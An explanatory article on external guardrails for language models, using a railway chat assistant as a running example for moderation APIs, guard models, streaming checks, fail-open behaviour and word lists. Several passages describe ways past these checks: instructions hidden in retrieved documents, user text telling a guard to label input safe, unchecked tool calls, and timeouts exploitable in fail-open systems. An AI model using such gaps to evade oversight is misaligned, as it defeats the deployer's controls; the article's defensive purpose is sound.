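# External guardrails for language models: rules and moderation APIs against toxic and false output

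## What an external guardrail is

An external guardrail is a check outside a language model that reads the model's input or output and can block, change or report it. Developers use guardrails against many risks, from leaks of private data to illegal advice. The available tools most widely address toxic language and false statements. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compared six guardrail toolkits on eight kinds of risk, and these were the only two that all six covered.

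Suppose a customer asks a railway's chat assistant whether she can get a refund on a ticket she cancelled. Her message first goes through an input check for abuse and for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. If the check finds either, the model never receives the message and the customer gets a fixed reply. Otherwise the model drafts an answer. An output check then examines the draft, perhaps scoring it for abusive language and comparing it with the railway's refund terms. Only a draft that passes reaches the customer. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence for NVIDIA's open-source toolkit of that name. Checks can also run at other points, but NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output checks as the most common.

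None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. The railway may have no access to them anyway. Many deployers rent a black-box model, which they can query without being able to see its weights or training data. They can still add a guardrail, because it needs only the model's input and output text.

The alternative is safety fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights so that the model itself produces less harmful output. Rebedea and colleagues call constraints trained into the model "embedded" and external ones "programmable", and advise developers to use both. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that fine-tuning has brought large practical gains but no guarantees.

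An external guardrail leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a deployer can add, tighten or remove a check without retraining, and can keep the check when switching to another model. The model's own tendencies also stay the same. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 720 prompts that two public test sets label as harmful. The model answered 527 of them on its own, and 17 when an input check built on a scoring model called Jev was placed in front of it. The model itself was the same in both cases, so anyone who reached it without going through the check would still get the 527 answers.

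### Three kinds of check

Rule-based enforcement uses checks written by hand: word lists, text patterns, required formats and scripted replies. The deployer must know in advance what the unwanted text looks like, and someone must keep the rules up to date. Rules work very well when the unwanted text has a fixed form. Han, Avestimehr and He (2025) report in *Bridging the Safety Gap* that a light rule-based wrapper handled malicious web links in model output with 100% accuracy, in 1.06 seconds per query and without another model call. They add that such rules fail on risks that depend on a text's meaning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) lists satire and coded language as typical problem cases.

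A moderation API is a hosted service that takes text and returns scores or flags for set categories of harm. It uses a classifier, a model that the vendor has trained on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier of this kind never receives the policy itself. People label thousands of texts under the policy, and the classifier learns to infer from those labels which texts violate it.

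The vendor of a moderation API does most of the work. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the classifier behind OpenAI's service was built. The team repeatedly sampled real traffic and scored it with the current version of the model. They then sent human labellers three groups of texts: a random sample, texts with high scores, and texts on which the model was least certain. For rare kinds of content, this selection found up to 22 times more undesired text than random sampling alone.

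The deployer has a smaller share of the decisions. OpenAI's moderation API currently returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, none of which is called toxicity. Hateful language counts as "hate" if it targets a group defined by a trait such as race or religion, and as "harassment" if it targets a group such as chess players. The deployer has to decide which categories matter under its own policy and set a threshold for each, the score at which the check acts. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to treat the scores as signals for that policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

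In the third kind of check, a language model receives a written policy along with the text and judges the text against it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone may download and run, works this way and returns its reasoning with its verdict. The deployer has to supply the policy, which OpenAI recommends should contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples of each. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). The deployer also needs computing power and some tolerance for delay.

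Changing the policy of a policy-reading model means editing a document, whereas a traditional classifier would need retraining. But the more flexible model can be less accurate. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. In sensitive areas such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and has the slower policy-reading model review only that.

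A guard model is any model used to classify text as allowed or not, whether a vendor hosts it or the deployer runs it. The term includes both the classifier behind a moderation API and a model that takes a policy as input. Products often combine different kinds of guardrail. According to AWS's documentation, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers word filters, denied topics, content filters and a check of replies against a source.

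These tools grew out of the moderation of reader comments. *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations* (Adams, 2018) recounts that in 2016 the newspaper could open comments on only about 10 percent of its articles, because careful moderation took its staff so long. In February 2017 Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google's parent company, launched Perspective API, which scored comments by their similarity to ones that people had called toxic. Nieman Lab lists the Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia among its first testers. By May 2018 the Times had tripled the number of articles with comments. At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), but Jigsaw is closing it at the end of 2026. OpenAI released its moderation endpoint in August 2022, at first only for text from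 its own API (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). Both services used fixed categories, and neither suited the long exchanges typical of chat assistants. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts them with later, more flexible tools. From 2023 developers could program their own checks with NeMo Guardrails or the Guardrails AI library, or run an open guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts prompts and replies into categories that the user can specify.

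### Toxic language and factual error

Toxicity means rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive language, as the policy in force defines it. A check can often detect it from the text alone. For example, a reply that calls a customer an idiot breaks most policies, whatever the customer asked. A vendor can therefore sell the same toxicity classifier to thousands of deployers without knowing anything about their businesses.

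The text alone is not always enough to determine whether it is harmful. Markov and colleagues would label "I will kill you" as violence but concede that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. Perspective scored short texts in isolation, so a sentence received the same score wherever it appeared. Hartmann and colleagues object that a sentence's toxicity depends on who is speaking, to whom, and under what norms.

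A guardrail can almost never detect a factual error from the text alone. If the assistant tells the customer that she has 30 days to claim her refund, the check needs something to compare that claim with. This may be a rule, such as one that allows the assistant to state only a 14-day refund period, or a grounding source, which is the document or passage against which a check tests an answer. In the fact-checking component that Rebedea and colleagues built, a language model receives an evidence text and the assistant's reply, and must answer yes or no to whether the evidence supports the reply, without using outside knowledge.

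Such a check measures groundedness, which is whether a given source supports a text, rather than truth. If the railway's refund terms are out of date, a reply that repeats them is grounded but false. A reply can also be true but ungrounded if it covers a point that the terms omit.

Setting up a moderation API does not address false answers. None of OpenAI's thirteen categories concerns falsehood. The tools on the market also focus more on content safety. *Guardrails*, a catalogue in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists seventeen tools under content safety and one under hallucination (a model's fabrications), although a few of its general-purpose tools also test groundedness. Yet deployers may well have more need of checks for hallucination than for toxicity. Han and colleagues built their system on the premise that well-developed models seldom produce toxic text but often hallucinate, so it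 screens users' messages for toxicity and the model's replies for hallucination.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard can avoid both misses and over-blocking if and only if its policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether a given text violates it. A ban on listed phrasings is decidable, but a requirement that text be true is not, even for statements of arithmetic. Any guard that tries to enforce truth will misjudge infinitely many texts.

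The theorem does not quantify how often errors occur in ordinary use, and a filter can still be worth having. Amer and colleagues conclude that a requirement defined by meaning or effect should be expressed as a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use.

### Counting the errors

A check can let bad content through (a miss, or false negative) or block acceptable content (over-blocking, or a false positive). The table shows a made-up example in which a check screens 100 replies, 10 of which break the policy, and blocks every reply it flags.

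| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9 (over-blocking) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all content that is bad before any check, here 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of bad content that the check catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the check flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.
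- Precision is the share of flagged content that is really bad, here 8 of 17, or 47%.

A check's recall, *r*, is the share of bad content it flags, and its false positive rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable content it flags. Its precision, the share of flagged content that is bad, also depends on the base rate, *b*, which is the share of all content that is bad. Precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When bad content is so rare that *f*(1 − *b*) is larger than *rb*, most of what the check flags is acceptable.

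Now suppose the railway's assistant is a large public service that sends 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 0.5% break its toxicity policy. These figures are also invented. On an average day, 5,000 replies are toxic and 995,000 are acceptable. The check from the table would catch 4,000 of the toxic replies and miss 1,000. It would also block 99,500 acceptable replies, so fewer than 4 in 100 blocked replies would be toxic. Reducing the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to about 29%. Reaching 80% precision with the same recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

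Some real base rates are lower than 0.5%. In the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless when harmful content is so rare. Even at a base rate of 0.5%, a check that never fired would be right about 99.5% of the assistant's replies. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when auditing their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors could look excellent because nearly everything was harmless. They audited small samples of suspect content in each category instead.

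Published test results need the same care. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested a check that, at the setting where 17 harmful prompts were still answered, blocked 698 of 720 harmful prompts and 24 of 250 harmless ones. That is a recall of 97%, a false positive rate of 9.6% and a precision of 97%. But about three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If only 0.5% had been harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 5%. Precision on ordinary traffic with that base rate would probably be higher, because the harmless prompts came from a test set designed to provoke needless refusals, with questions such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. A deployer can find out how much higher only by measuring the false positive rate on its own traffic.

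## Where the checks sit and what happens when one fires

A rule like "no toxic replies" is too vague to enforce, because two people could disagree about whether a reply complies. Safety classifiers depend on clear definitions of harmful content, and OpenAI counts writing these definitions among the biggest challenges for developers. The deployer therefore needs a precise written policy before deciding where to put the checks.

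### Writing the policy

The railway could replace "no toxic replies" with three statements, each with an invented example on either side of the line:

| A reply breaks the policy if it | Violates | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| insults the customer or anyone else | "Only an idiot would miss that deadline." | "You wrote that the conductor called you an idiot. I have filed your complaint." |
| demeans people for a trait such as religion or nationality | "People from that country never pay their fares." | "Conductors may not treat you differently because of your nationality." |
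| threatens anyone | "Complain again and you will regret it." | "You may have to pay a fine if you travel without a ticket." |

The word "idiot" appears in both a forbidden and an allowed reply, so a labeller or a model can learn from the examples that the word alone does not make a reply a violation. OpenAI recommends including four to six short borderline examples. It also advises policy writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. The railway might add, for instance, that a reply that files a complaint and also insults the customer is a violation.

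Customers' messages need a separate policy from the assistant's replies. A customer who swears about a cancelled train still needs an answer, although the railway would never let its assistant swear back. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a short policy for user messages that prohibits requests for harmful content, such as how to build a pipe bomb, but allows benign mentions of a sensitive topic, such as a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. Under the policy, the guard model must also never follow instructions inside the message, since a user could write "label this as safe".

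The verdict on a reply should depend on what it contains. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but a refusal is safe, and so is an explanation of how investigators study fires. But a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the procedure is unsafe.

A policy on false answers has to name the source that answers are checked against. For example, the railway could require any refund deadline in a reply to match its current refund terms.

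OpenAI suggests running a new policy through its policy-reading model before enforcing it, to find overly broad definitions. It has also found that putting several policies into one prompt reduces accuracy somewhat, so the railway may get better results by checking separately for toxicity and for leaks of private data.

### What a check can cover at each position

Suppose the railway's assistant can now search the refund terms, look up bookings and issue refunds. It does this through tools, software functions that the model calls by writing a tool's name and arguments. The railway can place checks on the user's input, retrieved documents, tool calls and the output.

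An input check that runs before the main model saves the cost of running the model on blocked messages. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* documents a setting that limits the delay by running the check alongside the main model and holding the reply until the check has finished. With this setting, the main model also runs on messages that the check then blocks.

An input check runs before the model replies, so it cannot examine the reply. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into instructions for making a poison after several paragraphs. They also describe conversations that escalate so slowly that each message looks acceptable by itself.

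Retrieved documents, such as web pages, may contain instructions aimed at the model, for example an order to ignore its rules. A check on the user's message alone would not cover these instructions. The deployer has to send the documents to a check as well, and the default settings may not do this.

Amazon Bedrock's groundedness check, for example, requires the deployer to tag one text as the grounding source and another as the user's query. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Bedrock then exempts both texts from every other filter, including those for hateful content and prompt attacks. If the railway tags its refund terms and the customer's question this way, the abuse filter will examine neither. To restore the other filters, the deployer must add a second label, "guard_content", to each text.

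A related setting lets the deployer mark only part of a conversation for checking, such as the latest message. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that marking even one block makes the guardrail skip all unmarked text, but it also gives an example in which a word filter still applies to unmarked text. A deployer can find out which happens by putting a forbidden test word in each field and checking the guardrail's report.

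Checking documents can also cause over-blocking. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, JDA reported that a violence filter was blocking answers from a forensic engineering firm's assistant. The assistant searched the firm's case files, which described forklift accidents in the language of court records and insurance claims.

Tool calls have the largest documented gaps. OpenAI offers inline moderation, which returns moderation scores together with a generated reply, and AWS lets deployers attach a guardrail to a model call. Their coverage differs:

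| Text | OpenAI inline moderation | Bedrock guardrail on a Converse call |
|---|---|---|
| User's message and model's reply | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments the model writes for a tool | Yes | No |
| Results the tool returns | Yes | No |
| Tool descriptions and schemas | No | No |

OpenAI's moderation does not cover tool names or schemas, which define the arguments a tool accepts. These omissions matter most when an outside party wrote the tool, because the model uses the name and description to decide when and how to call it. On Bedrock, coverage also depends on how a document reaches the model. The guardrail can examine refund terms that a railway pastes into the prompt, but not the same terms when a search tool returns them.

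AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows how to cover tool interactions with three separate calls to the guardrail. The first checks incoming data before the model runs. The second checks a tool's arguments before the tool runs and can cancel the tool call. The third checks the tool's result before the model receives it. The sample code for checking arguments sends only top-level text to the guardrail, so a message nested inside a list would go unchecked.

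A check on tool arguments has to run before the tool does. Once the assistant has issued a refund, an output check can stop the message announcing it but not the payment. AWS suggests mixing guardrail calls with fast fixed checks. A toxicity score is of little use for checking a refund, and a rule that caps the amount at the ticket price would work better.

Only an output check can catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. Deployers should make sure they have one, because the gateway plugin described in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* checks only input by default. Bedrock's guardrails also don't check a model's reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so a product that displays the reasoning displays unchecked text.

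An output check may still base its decision on the prompt instead of the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested their guard model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. An early version got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Nearly 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the model had learned to rely on the prompt and largely ignore the reply. They trained it further on 106,043 replies designed around its mistakes, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. False positives fell by 38%.

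### Checking a reply while it streams

Chat assistants commonly stream their replies, displaying the text as the model produces it. The deployer must either hold text back until it passes a check or accept that customers may read it before the check finishes.

Suppose a reply has 400 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Checking the whole reply before showing it makes the customer wait 8 seconds, plus the time the check takes. Checking after every 50 tokens lets the first text appear after about 1 second, but it takes eight checks instead of one. If each check covers everything written so far, the eight checks process 1,800 tokens in total instead of 400. The first seven also run on an unfinished reply.

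OpenAI's inline moderation returns its scores only after the model has generated the whole reply, even when the reply streams. A deployer who wants earlier verdicts has to send pieces of the reply to the separate moderation endpoint. A guardrail product from F5 also collects the whole reply before checking it.

Other services check the text in pieces. By default, Bedrock holds back each chunk until the guardrail has scanned it. Its asynchronous mode, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, shows text immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a violation. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, offers the same choice. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that the asynchronous warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters a token, that is about 5 seconds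 of the railway's reply. The application then has to remove words the customer may already have read.

Microsoft recommends the default, buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. The railway's assistant is closer to the first group.

The size of the pieces is usually adjustable. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, Bedrock's agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default, which is less than a typical sentence. Larger pieces mean fewer calls to the guardrail, but each piece takes longer to reach the customer.

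Small pieces of a reply are hard to judge. Lenin and colleagues note that a reply beginning "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed recipe. A streaming check can therefore fire on a reply that would have stayed safe, or fire only after the harmful part has appeared. The guard built by Lenin and colleagues scores every token. It stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975, which lets it catch very short harmful answers, or if two in a row score at least 0.70, which lets it catch a gradual drift into harm.

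False positives also accumulate across repeated checks. If each of eight checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable reply, about 7.7% of acceptable replies would be stopped. Verdicts on successive versions of the same reply are not fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still above 1%.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested how well a classifier trained on complete replies judges partial ones. On complete replies, the 7-billion-parameter classifier passed 93.3% of benign replies and caught 92.3% of harmful ones. When it judged each reply token by token as the text grew, it caught 98.4% of harmful replies but passed only 63.2% of benign ones. A monitor of the same size that the team trained to judge partial text passed 97.7% of benign replies and caught 97.2% of harmful ones. A deployer therefore has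 reason to ask whether a vendor trained its classifier on partial text.

Even guards built for streaming can fire too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies. Two existing streaming guards tended to fire before that token, while the paper's own guard fired closer to it.

Checking sentence by sentence is a compromise. In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the guard checks one sentence while the main model writes the next, and the customer sees only sentences that have passed. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. On the team's own test set, which includes long passages of reasoning, three guards designed for complete replies wrongly flagged between 45% and 59% of safe replies. The team's guard had an advantage there because it was trained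 on the same kind of data.

For the railway, each 20-token sentence would be ready to check after 0.4 seconds. Checking each sentence separately could work well for insults and threats, which rarely need more than one sentence, but it is riskier for facts. "You can claim a refund" may be false until the next sentence adds "if you cancelled before departure". Bedrock's check for whether a reply answers the question has a similar problem. It treats the whole reply as relevant if any chunk is, so a customer may receive an entire irrelevant reply before Bedrock marks it.

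### Choosing what to do with a flag

A system can flag text without blocking it. OpenAI advises treating moderation scores as signals and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If a customer mentions suicide and the assistant responds with sympathy and the number of a crisis line, a system that blocks every flagged reply could keep the customer from seeing that number.

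Blocking is the simplest and most predictable action, since the customer gets a fixed message that the deployer wrote in advance. It suits serious violations, where no part of the reply is worth keeping, but when the check is wrong, the customer loses a good answer. The application also has to recognise a block. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure returns error code 400 for a blocked prompt, but an ordinary success code for a filtered reply, with "content_filter" as the reason it ended. An application that ignores the difference may show a technical error or half an answer. At JDA's engineering firm, users received a message about an aborted stream.

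Masking replaces the offending words and keeps the rest. It works for short, self-contained items such as an email address, but deleting a few words does not make a hateful argument acceptable. In AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, masking is available only for sensitive information. Bedrock reports the same stop reason, "guardrail_intervened", for masked and blocked replies, so an application that responds to it with an apology will throw away usable answers. To tell masked replies from blocked ones, the deployer has to turn on a detailed trace. The trace contains the original names and addresses, so it needs the same protection as other private data.

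The application can also discard the draft and ask the model for another. This may produce an acceptable answer if the problem was an unlucky choice of words, but it takes more time and requires a second model call. Azure also charges for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it.

Regeneration also gives the check another chance to miss a toxic draft. Suppose half of the model's drafts for a question are toxic, and the check catches 80% of those and never blocks an acceptable draft. If the application sends a fixed message after a block, 10% of the customers who ask will receive a toxic reply. If it regenerates once instead, the figure rises to 14%, because 40% of customers get a second draft and a tenth of those drafts are toxic and pass. Limiting retries and then sending a fixed message keeps this risk down.

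In rewriting, a model repairs the draft instead of starting again. This can remove a rude remark while keeping a correct explanation, and some systems use it to correct facts automatically. But the rewritten text is new model output, so it needs its own check.

A person can weigh context that a classifier lacks, so human review is attractive for ambiguous cases and for decisions with lasting consequences, such as closing a customer's account. But a large service may flag too many replies for people to review. In the earlier example of a service that sends a million replies a day, the check flagged 103,500 of them. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take 1,725 hours a day. Customers in a live chat would also have to wait. The railway could send only borderline cases to its staff and give the customer a fixed message in the meantime.

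A good way to introduce a new check is to log its flags without acting on them, although this protects nobody in the meantime. AWS calls this detect mode and recommends it for comparing settings and finding false positives before customers are affected. The railway could run a new toxicity check this way on ordinary traffic and read a sample of what it flags before allowing it to block.

### When the check itself fails

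A hosted check can time out or return an error. A system fails open if it then lets the text through, and fails closed if it holds the text back.

Azure OpenAI fails open, meaning that if its content filter is down or too slow, it completes the request without filtering and reports success. The only sign is an error message inside the filter results, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. An application that checks only the success code would display unfiltered text without anyone noticing.

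With OpenAI's inline moderation, the developer decides what to do when a check fails to return scores. The model still generates its reply, but the scores for the input or the output may be replaced by an error object. OpenAI's sample code then stops with an error, so it fails closed. Since the reply already exists, an application could instead hold it and send it to the moderation endpoint for another check.

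Gateways differ in what they do by default when a check is unavailable. LangWatch replaces the reply with an error if an output check is unavailable, although deployers can change this. TrueFoundry lets requests continue when a guardrail service fails, to keep the application available. A deployer who switches gateways could therefore change what happens in an outage without intending to.

Whether the system should fail open or closed depends on how much harm an unchecked reply can do and how much customers lose without an answer. The same service normally sends about 41,700 replies an hour, of which 0.5% are toxic. If the check is down for an hour and the system fails open, about 208 toxic replies will go out, of which a working check with 80% recall would have stopped about 167. If the system fails closed, about 41,500 acceptable replies will not arrive.

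These figures assume that failures are unrelated to content. If the system fails open, an attacker who found that very long messages made the check time out could get anything past the check.

A deployer can set a different rule for what happens when each check is down. If the fact check is down, the railway might block replies about refunds, because a wrong payment is hard to recover, and send customers a link to the refund terms instead. If the toxicity check is down, it could fall back on a word list on its own servers. It should record any replies it lets through unchecked so that it can check them once the service returns.

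## Writing rules with word lists, patterns and scripted replies

A word list on the railway's own servers keeps working when a hosted check goes down, and is also the easiest guardrail to build. A program compares each reply with a list of forbidden words and blocks any reply that contains one, though deciding what counts as a match is hard.

### Matching words and patterns

A computer treats "Idiot", "idiot" and "ïdiot" as different strings, so a word filter first normalises the text, converting variants of a word to one standard form. It usually changes capitals to small letters, strips accents and deletes invisible characters that someone may have inserted to break up a word. Some filters also convert digits used as letters, so that "1d10t" becomes "idiot". Letters from other alphabets need a table of look-alikes, because the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" look the same but have different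 codes.

Normalising too much creates new errors. To catch "r a t", a filter might delete all spaces, but then "for a ticket" becomes "foraticket", which contains "rat". Converting digits to letters turns "30 days" into "eo days", which would break any later rule about numbers. The program should keep the original text and give each rule the version it needs.

A substring match fires wherever the banned letters appear in sequence, so a ban on "rat" would also block "separate" and "operator". A whole-word match fires only when the banned word stands alone, so it lets "separate" through but misses "rats" unless the list includes plurals and other forms. It also requires finding where words begin and end, which is harder in Chinese because it is written without spaces between words.

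A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings. For example, `\bidiot(s|ic)?\b` matches "idiot", "idiots" and "idiotic". Each `\b` marks the edge of a word, and the question mark makes the ending optional. Regular expressions work best on text with a fixed form and varying content, such as card numbers, booking codes and sums of money.

An allow-list specifies what may pass. It can hold exceptions to a ban, such as a surname that is also an insult, or replace the ban altogether. If the railway's assistant may link only to the railway's own website, nobody has to keep track of malicious sites, but the rule also blocks any useful link missing from the list.

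### Five replies and a small rule set

The rules below check the assistant's replies for two insults and for a wrong refund period. One of the insults is "Kraut", a derogatory word for a German. The railway's customers have 14 days to claim a refund.

```
banned = {idiot, idiots, kraut, krauts}
allowed_periods = {14}

letters = reply in lower case, accents removed, 0→o, 1→i, 3→e
plain   = reply in lower case, digits unchanged

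for each whole word in letters:
    if the word is in banned:
        block the reply and log the word

for each sentence in plain that contains "refund":
    for each number followed by "day" or "days":
        if the number is not in allowed_periods:
            block the reply and log the number

if no rule has blocked the reply:
    send it
```

| Reply | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Only an 1D10T would miss that deadline." | Blocked for "idiot" | Yes |
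| "The dining car serves sausages with sauerkraut." | Sent | Yes |
| "I have filed your complaint that the conductor called you a kraut." | Blocked for "kraut" | No (over-blocking) |
| "Perhaps an adult could read the timetable to you." | Sent | No (a miss) |
| "You have 30 days to claim your refund." | Blocked for "30" | Yes |

With substring matching, the program would have blocked the sauerkraut too.

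The railway's policy allows the reply about the conductor, because it repeats the slur only to deal with a complaint. The railway could add an exception for words that follow "called you a", but that would also let through "The conductor rightly called you a kraut."

The remark about the timetable is insulting, although it contains no insulting words. Banning "adult" would block every reply about adult fares, and the assistant could still insult a customer in other words.

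The refund rule has similar problems. It would let through the false statement "You have a month to claim your refund". It would also block "Your refund will arrive within 5 days", which may be true, because the rule treats any number of days in a sentence about refunds as the deadline for claiming one.

### Strengths, upkeep and the C4 word list

Rules always give the same result for the same text, so a developer can test a change on old examples and see exactly which results differ. They also take little compute, since looking up a word in a stored set takes about as long with 10,000 entries as with ten. When a rule fires, the log can show which word triggered it, which makes a customer's complaint easy to investigate. Staff can also block a new insult within minutes of discovering it.

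The word list also needs regular updates because people invent new insults and spellings, and some entries turn out to block more good text than bad. A list written for another purpose may fit particularly poorly.

Google trained language models such as T5, which predate the current generation of chat assistants, on a collection of web pages called the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions, and it included "sex" as well as slurs.

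Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with a version made without this step. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21%). The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept. One likely reason is that a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word.

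Much of the removed text was not what the list was meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The team read a small sample by hand and judged 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

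The effect also differed by dialect:

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so these shares are estimates. The filter also threw away a whole web page for a single listed word, which is much harsher than checking a short reply. But a customer-service filter with the same list would make the same kind of mistake, and more often for some customers than for others. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists to build web corpora.

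### Formats, topics and scripted replies

A developer can restrict the form of the whole answer instead of searching it for bad words. A format validator checks whether a reply has the required structure, for example a yes-or-no field for whether a refund is due and a number for the days left to claim it. According to Dong and colleagues, the Guardrails AI library lets a developer specify this structure. If a reply doesn't match it, the library can write a corrective prompt, ask the model to try again and check the new reply.

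Other tools enforce the format while the model is writing. Guidance can make the output match a regular expression, and LMQL can rule out tokens before the model chooses the next one. This prevents malformed replies instead of repairing them, but the deployer needs control over token selection or a vendor that offers the feature.

A well-formed answer can still be false. A validator that requires a whole number of days accepts 30 as readily as 14. The railway could avoid this by having its application insert the refund period from the current terms, so the model never writes the number. Free-text fields, such as an explanation to the customer, still need another check.

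A denied topic is a subject that the assistant must not discuss. NVIDIA gives politics as an example for its toolkit. Word lists handle topics badly. A ban on "election" would block a notice that trains will run late on election day, while a question about whether the transport minister should resign might contain no listed word. Services such as Amazon Bedrock therefore let the deployer describe the topic in ordinary language and add sample phrases. A model then judges whether a message falls under the topic. The deployer still writes the rule by hand, but the matching is less predictable than a word search.

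A scripted flow sets the course of a conversation as well as its wording. NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* describes such flows for NeMo Guardrails, in which developers write them in a language called Colang. The railway could script its answer about refund deadlines like this:

```
define user ask refund deadline
  "How long do I have to claim a refund?"
  "When is it too late to get my money back?"
```

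define bot give refund deadline
  "You can claim a refund within 14 days of cancelling."

define flow
  user ask refund deadline
  bot give refund deadline
```

This example is written in Colang 1.0, the version in the toolkit's initial releases, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*. The first block lists sample questions, the second contains the fixed reply, and the third connects them.

The customer does not have to type one of the sample questions exactly. NVIDIA divides the handling of a message into four steps, which Dong and colleagues describe in more detail:

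1. The toolkit turns the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the sample messages with the most similar embeddings. A language model uses these to name the customer's intent, here "ask refund deadline".
2. The toolkit looks for a flow that fits this intent.
3. The flow determines what the assistant does next. If no flow fits, a language model proposes a step, using the most similar flows as examples.
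4. The assistant sends the scripted reply. If the developer has not written one, a language model composes it.

A single message can require three model calls, so a scripted flow may be much slower than a word list. The reply is fixed, but the decision to send it depends on how well the toolkit matches the message. A customer who asks "How long will my refund take?" might receive the deadline for claiming one, because the question resembles the sample questions. The railway should test the flow with questions that should not trigger it. Rebedea and colleagues advise testing such rules thoroughly before they go into production, especially rules that concern safety.

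Scripts are useful when the exact wording matters. A sample NeMo script on Mintlify, a documentation site, has fixed refusals for hate speech, violence and self-harm. The self-harm reply expresses sympathy and suggests talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person. It gives no crisis number, but a deployer could add one once, and every user whose message triggers the reply would then receive it.

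### The names that stopped ChatGPT

OpenAI has used a much blunter rule, apparently to prevent false statements about particular people. In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five more names that triggered it: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre that Zittrain directs, published a screenshot in which ChatGPT answered the question "Who is Jonathan Zittrain?" with only "I'm unable to produce a response."

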